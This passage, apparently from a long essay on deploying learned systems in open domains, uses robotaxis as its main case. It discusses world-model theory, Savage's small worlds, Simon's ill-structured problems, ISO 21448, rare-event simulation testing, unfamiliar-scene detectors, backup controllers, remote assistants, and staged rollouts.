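Later results relax some of the assumptions. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the theorem in 2025 to series of decisions that do affect the environment. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent that can reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned to predict the effects of its actions. The goals need several steps because a fixed response can be enough for a one-step goal, according to *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026). *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) is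 closer to a robotaxi's situation because it derives a partial world model from competence at a limited set of tasks.

Knowing what influences what may not help much by itself. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) found in its tests that systems that recovered this structure more accurately were not generally better at predicting outcomes under different conditions. So a correct diagram of causes would not necessarily enable a driving system to cope with a new kind of closure. This result is compatible with Richens and Everitt's theorem, which also requires the strength of each influence.

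Mitchell's explanation covers more of the cases than the others, but this also makes it harder to test, because almost any failure could be attributed to some gap in a system's model. The other explanations help explain how such gaps arise. If a car's training never includes wipers running on a dry day, the car can do equally well by learning to respond to the wipers or to the rain, and the shortcut goes unnoticed until one occurs without the other.

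### How sharp the line is between closed and open domains

The table lists chess as a closed domain and the road as an open one. Two older works suggest that the difference depends partly on what people choose to leave out.

In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage (1972) sets out a theory of rational decisions in which a person lists the available acts, the possible states of the world and the consequence of each act in each state. One of his examples is a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has to decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. Two states and three acts give six consequences, which anyone can write out. Savage thought it was beyond human power to plan a picnic or play a game of chess this way.

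People therefore confine their attention to what he called a small world, a simplified situation in which they can make such a list. He could not formulate criteria for choosing one and thought the choice might be a matter of judgement and experience. He also noticed that the outcomes in a small world are not really final. In one of his examples, a man called Jones has to choose between a sedan, a convertible and keeping his thousand dollars. Getting the convertible is an outcome in the small world, but its value depends on what happens in the larger one, such as whether Jones gets his holiday somewhere warm or has to pay for an illness. Similarly, capturing a piece is a definite outcome in chess, but the robot in Moscow had to move an arm in a room with a child to do it.

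Savage showed that a small world can be perfectly consistent and still misleading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Jones thinks a sunny summer and a rainy one are equally likely, and that a convertible is worth three times as much to him in a sunny one. If he bets on the weather with a convertible as the prize, his choices will be consistent, but an observer who assumed that the prize always had the same value would conclude that Jones put the chance of sun at 75 per cent. Savage thought people were unlikely to be misled by such a small world, but admitted that he had no practical test for detecting one.

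Savage thought that any realistic use of his decision theory depended on small worlds. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, quotes him as calling it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply the theory outside a small world, but Savage used those words for a more extreme idea, that people should plan their entire lives in advance down to the smallest detail.

In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, lists six requirements that people had proposed for a well-structured problem. They include a definite test for solutions, a way to represent every state that might come up, and an accurate account of how the outside world responds. The last is that all this must take only a practical amount of computation. Designing a house meets almost none of them, since nobody can list in advance every material and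 shape that an architect might consider.

Simon argued that chess is a well-structured problem only for a single move. A best move exists in principle, but players have to rely on approximate evaluations, and the move they rate highest may not win. A player can't take back a move, and the opponent may reply unexpectedly. The player has to keep redefining the problem, so Simon considered a whole game ill-structured.

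Simon was writing when chess programs were still weak, but AlphaZero's errors in fortresses are an example of the gap he described between an evaluation and the actual game. The gap disappears in endings that a tablebase covers. How well structured a problem is therefore depends partly on how much the player can compute, as Simon emphasised.

The line between chess and driving is blurred in practice, but they still differ in principle. The value of a chess position follows entirely from the rules, so enough calculation would expose any error. On the road, a car may need facts it could not calculate from its description of the road, such as why a patrol car is weaving across the lanes.

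Because Simon found no sharp boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems, he saw no reason to think that programs would need wholly new methods for the ill-structured ones. Recent scores on ARC-AGI-3 give his view some support, because general-purpose models discovered rules that nobody had given them. But people had already formalised those games by choosing the grid, the actions and the goal.

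### People also fail in rare situations

It would be unfair to expect learning systems to anticipate every situation, since people don't either. People also drive into floods and past stopped school buses. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored less than half on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, and shuffled chess pieces seemed to be as difficult for people as for a network. Even experts with plenty of time can fail to foresee the results of their decisions. Simon mentions, for example, that Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs often leaked.

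The evidence suggests that people and machines make different mistakes. The insurance institute found that Waymo's cars run into the vehicle in front far less often than people do, typically through ordinary lapses such as looking away or following too closely. The cars' reported failures include driving between the cones around a closed lane and losing track of an officer who was briefly out of sight, mistakes an attentive driver would be less likely to make.

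The Atari study is a more direct comparison because people and agents played the same altered games. People coped much better. They already knew about things like roads and cars, which gave them an advantage, but people usually have that advantage in real life too.

In chess, a person can see that a fortress will hold when a program can't, but the program will find combinations that nearly every person would miss. Over a match, a human player's occasional success in a fortress does not make up for those missed combinations.

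People can also respond when they don't understand a situation, as Hogan did when he stayed behind the patrol car. The simulated robots had something like a warning. When SAC agents took over Humanoid from other SAC agents, they estimated their future reward in each state. The estimates averaged about 100 in states where the agents went on to fail, 305 where they succeeded, and 590 in their own usual states. The estimates overlapped a good deal, which made them an unreliable warning. The agents also had no way to ask for help or hand back control.

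## How far to rely on a learned system

The simulated robots could not ask for help, but the people who deploy a learned system can give it a way to ask. They can also take several precautions earlier, starting with deciding where to use the system.

### Limiting the domain

A company sets its cars' operational design domain by listing the conditions in which they may drive. For example, it may allow them to drive only on the mapped streets of one city, at up to 45 miles per hour, and not in heavy rain. The software checks these conditions against the map, the sensor readings and the weather reports. When a condition no longer holds, the car has to leave the area or stop. Waymo describes its cars as Level 4. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a car at this level drives without human help only within such limits,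 and has to bring itself to a safe stop if something fails.

Limiting the domain also removes situations that nobody has thought of. Suppose that, of the 10,000 rare kinds of situation the invented taxi fleet can meet, 3,000 occur only on freeways. If the fleet stays off freeways, it avoids them all, and its 90 mistakes a day fall to about 63. Nobody has to identify the 3,000 kinds first, whereas training the fleet to handle them might require examples of each.

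But the list describes conditions, and many hazards are events that can happen under any of them. Waymo's cars passed school buses and misread a police officer's absence on streets where the company meant them to drive. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) warns that a description of the domain, in words or as a formal model, may not capture every scenario.

Setting the right limits is also hard. *When and How Severely* (2026) examines how much sensor noise a driving model can tolerate. A single limit for all driving was much stricter than necessary in four of six scenarios, so the study sets a separate limit for each. It also adds a cap on the rate of severe errors, because two disturbances can push a car off its path by the same average distance while one causes severe errors more often. Separate limits let the car drive in more conditions, but the software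 must recognise which scenario it is in before it can apply the right one.

### Known and unknown hazards

The international standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) deals with cars that behave dangerously although nothing in them is broken. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a failed sensor. ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, the term that NHTSA's head used about emergency scenes. Such insufficiencies arise when the designers specified the wrong behaviour or the system does not perform well enough. ISO notes that they are particularly relevant to machine learning.

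The standard sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. These examples illustrate the four combinations.

| | Known to the developers | Unknown to the developers |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | A red traffic light on a clear day | A carnival float that the car would pass safely |
| Hazardous | A flooded road | A stopped school bus, after an update whose side effect nobody has noticed |

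Developers can test the known hazards one by one, then change the design or restrict the domain. For unknown hazards, *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) summarises the requirement as estimating the remaining risk and showing that it meets a criterion set beforehand. ISO's example of a criterion is one accident per X kilometres, derived from traffic statistics. ISO does not specify X, but for fatal accidents any reasonable value would require the hundreds of millions of miles of test driving that Kalra and Paddock calculated.

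Ansys, a simulation-software company, says the priority is to discover unknown hazardous situations. This is necessary, but Waymo's recalls show that a car can still mishandle a hazard its designers know about.

### Searching for failures before release

A developer can keep some situations out of training and use them as a test. This reveals a weakness only if the test situations differ from training in the respect that matters, which CoinRun's new levels did not. A trained opponent can search for weaknesses without being told where to look, but it can reach only the situations that its own moves produce.

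On the road, the main difficulty is that dangerous moments are rare. Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously once in a million encounters, and the car being tested crashes in one in ten of these cases. Its true crash rate is 1 in 10 million encounters, so if dangerous cut-ins were as rare in simulation as on the road, engineers would have to simulate a billion encounters to see about 100 crashes. They can instead make the cut-ins more common in simulation and then correct the measured crash rate for the change.

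Instead, they can make the simulated drivers cut in dangerously in one encounter out of ten. The car now crashes once in 100 encounters, and 10,000 encounters produce about 100 crashes. Each crash counts for less, because the engineers made its cause 100,000 times more common than it really is. Its weight is

w = (real probability of the cut-in) / (simulated probability) = (1/1,000,000) / (1/10) = 1/100,000

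The estimated crash rate is the sum of the weights divided by the number of encounters, or 100 × (1/100,000) / 10,000, which is 1 in 10 million. The engineers get the same answer as before with a hundred-thousandth of the work.

Real traffic has far more possible manoeuvres than this, and making all of them aggressive would mostly produce crashes that could never happen in reality. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, therefore trained the surrounding vehicles to choose when to act dangerously and how. They removed the uneventful moments from the training data, the remedy Liu and Feng propose for the curse of rarity. They then tested a real automated car in simulated traffic on test tracks and found that the evaluation ran 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than with ordinary traffic.

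The weights are only as accurate as the engineers' estimates of how often each event happens on real roads. If drivers cut in ten times as often as the engineers believe, the true crash rate is ten times the estimate, however many encounters they simulate. The method also speeds up testing only for events that the simulator can produce. If the simulator doesn't include traffic breaks, engineers can't use it to discover that a car tries to overtake the police during one.

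Newer work tries to widen the range of events. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) covers research on generating hazardous scenarios that developers have not thought of, and *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* proposes using AI agents to produce edge cases. Such scenarios make useful tests, but they do little to help estimate the remaining risk because nobody knows how often they occur on real roads. The framework also describes edge cases as lying on the boundaries of the domain, but the officer hidden from a Waymo car by passing traffic was standing at a junction well inside it.

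### Detecting unfamiliar situations

Testing will miss some situations, so it would help if the system could recognise an unfamiliar one. One way is to measure how far a new scene is from the scenes in training. A neural network turns each camera image into a long list of numbers before it makes a decision, and similar scenes usually produce similar lists. Engineers store the lists from training. In use, a detector measures the distance from the current image's list to, say, the tenth closest stored list. It uses the tenth because a single odd training image could otherwise make an odd scene look familiar. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the detector raises an alarm.

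The engineers choose the threshold using familiar images that they kept out of training. If they set it so that 95 per cent of those images pass, the detector will wrongly flag the other 5 per cent. Suppose it also catches 95 per cent of unfamiliar moments, which would be a good result, and that one moment in 1,000 is unfamiliar. In 1,000 moments it then raises

- 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 correct alarms, and
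- 999 × 0.05 = 49.95 false ones.

The detector raises about 51 alarms, of which about one is correct. Its error rate is low for both familiar and unfamiliar moments, but familiar moments are so much more common that false alarms on 5 per cent of them outnumber correct alarms on nearly all the unfamiliar ones.

If each moment lasts a second, a car raises about three alarms a minute. Waymo reported in February 2026 that its cars drove 4 million miles a week and that about 70 remote staff were on duty at any time. At an average speed of 20 miles per hour, that is about 17 moving cars per staff member. If every alarm went to a person, each staff member would get nearly one a second.

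For half the alarms to be right, the detector would have to flag only about 1 in 1,000 familiar moments while still catching 95 per cent of the unfamiliar ones. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but it also makes the detector miss more unfamiliar moments. A larger share of alarms are right where unfamiliar moments are common. If one moment in ten is unfamiliar near roadworks, about two in three of the original detector's alarms there are right. A car could therefore slow slightly for an alarm on a quiet street and respond more strongly to one near roadworks.

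A second weakness is that distance from the training data does not measure danger. A new advertisement on a bus may look very unfamiliar and make no difference to how a car should drive. Koopman gives an example of the opposite case, a stop sign on a pole with a pedestrian's hand resting on it. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the pedestrian cross and go. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. Every part of both scenes is familiar, and a detector that compares whole images may find nothing unusual in either.

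In 2026 Koopman called detecting situations outside a system's training "far from a solved problem", because learned systems tend to be overconfident in exactly those situations. A detector can catch some of them early, but a car also needs to be reasonably safe in those the detector misses.

### Stopping and backup controllers

Once the software detects a problem, the simplest response is to stop. ISO calls the goal a "minimal risk condition", which for a car usually means being stopped at the side of the road. A chess program can wait as long as its clock allows, but a stopped car is still in other people's way.

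Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, describes a driverless shuttle behind a tractor-trailer that was slowly backing up to get more room. The truck's driver expected the vehicle behind to back up too, as a human driver would have. The shuttle could not drive in reverse, and the two collided.

Pulling over after a crash can do more harm than standing still. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian was pulling over because its software had misjudged the type of crash. Koopman, in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, notes that the car had sent a crash alert to its operations centre but did not wait for a reply. Moving out of traffic is a sensible rule after most crashes, but this fallback also failed in a rare situation.

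A backup controller is a simpler program that engineers can check thoroughly and that can overrule the learned one. It might do no more than calculate whether the car can still stop in time. For a speed *v*, a reaction time *t*, a braking rate *b* and a distance *d* to the nearest obstacle, the condition is

v·t + v²/(2b) ≤ d

With half a second to react and braking at 6 metres per second squared, a car needs about 16 metres to stop from 25 miles per hour and 73 metres from 60. If the learned controller proposes an action that would leave too little clear road to stop, a backup system brakes. The backup doesn't need to recognise the obstacle, so it works equally well for a snowman and a child.

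A simple backup protects well against collisions, as long as the sensors detect the obstacle and nothing can overrule the backup. Koopman notes that a Cruise car ran into a city bus, apparently because software that relied on the cameras overruled the laser sensors, which had detected the bus. A simple backup also can't enforce rules that weren't programmed into it. It would have allowed driving past a school bus or between the cones of a closed lane, since nothing was in the way.

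### Asking a person

When a car can't continue or resolve a question by itself, it can contact a remote assistant. Koopman argues that this makes current robotaxis a combination of computer and human driver, and that nobody could run them widely without the human. He thinks the car has to detect when it needs help, and the assistant needs enough information about the scene, and enough time and control, to solve the problem. The company also has to keep the assistant's mistakes acceptably rare, since the car may be unable to correct them.

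The first requirement is the hardest because remote staff can't answer a question that never reaches them. Waymo told the US Senate that its staff do not continuously watch the cars. If the software makes a mistake with high confidence, such as concluding that a school bus driver wants the car to move, it may not request help, and nobody finds out until something has happened. Koopman suggests that all the incidents in the news resulted from a failure to meet one of his four requirements. That is true almost by definition, because any mistake a car makes without asking for help counts as a failure to ask.

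Even after a car requests help, a remote assistant may have too little time to act. In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2025) thinks that ten seconds may be enough to take over on an empty highway, but that a person may need 45 seconds or a minute when a lot is going wrong. A car at 25 miles per hour covers about 500 metres in 45 seconds. He argues that in practice the car has to stabilise itself first, and the assistant can then help with the problems that remain.

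The operators agree with him about this. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies about their remote staff. The driverless-truck company Aurora replied that a truck which gets no answer should still be safe, for example by pulling off the freeway (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Zoox, a robotaxi company, wrote that its assistants do not have to respond in real time to prevent a collision. Waymo wrote that its cars' requests for help are not meant for avoiding collisions, and that the cars resolve the vast majority of these requests before anyone replies. Remote staff generally only advise the car, but Tesla's can drive it directly as a last resort, at up to 10 miles per hour.

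The companies also wrote that their cars can reject bad advice. In Waymo's example, a car delayed following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. This safeguard works when the car can check the advice against what it detects, but it is much weaker when the advice answers the question the car could not settle.

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, and asked a remote assistant whether it was "a school bus with active signals". The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered no, and the car drove past while the arms were still out. The car had met Koopman's first requirement and the assistant made the mistake, so at least one of the violations after Waymo's software update had a different immediate cause from the original fault. The NTSB is still investigating.

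In January 2024 a remote assistant had similarly told a Waymo car in San Francisco to go through a red light, and a moped rider who had a green light fell. Koopman concludes that remote assistants share the driving, whatever their employers call them. He would hold the manufacturer responsible if its software acts on bad advice, because blaming assistants would let companies pass the consequences to low-paid staff, possibly in another country.

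Markey's concern about foreign staff is harder to connect with the known mistakes. The assistant in the Austin case, for example, was in Michigan. About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines, and the median delay for a message is 250 milliseconds from abroad and 150 within the United States. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research showing that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but nobody has established a limit for giving advice. People take seconds to answer, so the extra tenth of a second from abroad probably matters little.

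The report's more important finding is that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Waymo wrote that its cars need help less often per mile than they used to. That could mean the software handles more situations correctly, or that it proceeds more often when it should request help. Koopman warns that pressure to reduce requests can cause the second. Outsiders would need data on both the requests and the mistakes made without requesting help to tell which explanation is right.

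### When every car asks at once

Remote assistance also depends on cars needing help at different times. Suppose a company's staff can answer 100 requests a minute and usually get 60. If a power cut raises the number to 130, the queue grows by 30 a minute. After an hour, 1,800 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait 18 minutes. The company could not predict this delay from its usual response time of a few seconds.

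The San Francisco power cut, which left nearly a third of the city dark, created a queue of this kind. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company had introduced its confirmation requests as a precaution during early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. Fortune (2025) quoted Koopman as calling the stoppage an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. Stanford CIS pointed to pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, a jam that may be hard to clear if each assistant deals with one car at a time.

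Companies can hire for such a surge, but most of the extra staff would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Zoox wrote that it monitors how busy its assistants are and takes cars out of service if necessary. Waymo's remedy, giving the cars information about power cuts, should shorten the queue, but it also removes some of the human checks that the company had considered prudent. Cummings said in *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (Insurance Journal, 2025) that the episode shows a need to regulate how operators use remote staff.

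### Releasing in stages

A company can release the system gradually to limit the damage from whatever it has missed. It might begin with a person in the driver's seat, then remove the person in one district, and then add faster roads and other cities. Before each stage, it should decide which results would make it stop.

The same approach works for updates. Suppose an update to the invented fleet contains a fault that appears once in 100,000 trips. With a million trips a day, it causes ten incidents a day, or 120 in total if the company needs 12 days to find and install a fix. If the company first installs the update in 1 per cent of its cars, the fault appears about once every ten days, so there might be one or two incidents before somebody notices. But when an update makes the cars safer, this delay leaves the other 99 per cent without it for longer.

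A small rollout stage can reveal only fairly common faults, as the rule of three implies, and it may miss faults that arise only in a large fleet. For example, a few dozen robotaxis in a power cut would not have overwhelmed Waymo's staff.

A long record can also give false confidence after a change. NASA's technology readiness scale has nine levels, and the highest means that a technology has been proven in operation. Cummings applies the scale to the Boeing 737 MAX, which regulators grounded after two fatal crashes. Versions of the 737 had flown for over fifty years and were at level 9, but she puts the MAX's new control software at about level 5 or 6. She thinks people assumed the software didn't need the scrutiny of a new component because the aircraft was so well established. Robotaxis get new software far more often than airliners do.

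Since its 2022 edition, ISO 21448 has required companies to monitor their systems in use. Koopman wants them to act the first time a problem occurs, even if nobody was hurt, and to look for problems before they occur. He observes that aviation did not become safe by waiting for planes to crash. Learning from incidents still requires a fix that works, and he cites a Wired article about a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help train Waymo's cars to stop for its buses.

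### What the choice depends on

How many of these precautions are worth taking depends first on what harm a mistake can do. If a chess program misjudges a fortress, someone loses a game or gets bad advice about one, so a player can benefit from the program without a detector or a backup. The same error rate would be unacceptable in a car, where a mistake can kill someone who never chose to rely on the system.

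It also matters whether anyone gains from a failure, because an opponent can create situations that would otherwise be rare. Cummings cites researchers who put four black-and-white stickers on a stop sign and made image-recognition software read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, which a separate standard covers. Few people would profit from confusing a robotaxi, but people try to deceive a program that approves payments every day. For such a program, limiting how much a single wrong decision can cost makes more sense than relying on a good record.

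The last consideration is who would do the job otherwise. In the invented split of crashes per million miles, people had 3.9 in ordinary situations and 0.1 in rare ones, and the robotaxi fleet had 1.0 and 0.3. If a crash in a rare situation does *k* times as much harm as an ordinary one, the fleet does less harm overall as long as

1.0 + 0.3k < 3.9 + 0.1k

which holds for any *k* below 14.5. Someone who refused to use the fleet because of its strange failures would then be accepting more harm, unless those failures were very much worse than ordinary crashes.

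How robotaxis compare with human drivers can depend on the kind of mistake. Five other vehicles also passed the school bus in Austin that morning, one of them following the Waymo car, so human drivers set a low standard here. Even so, Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, estimates very roughly that Waymo's cars have committed such violations perhaps ten times as often as people. If he is right, a city could reasonably welcome robotaxis on most of its streets and still keep them off school-bus routes when children are boarding.
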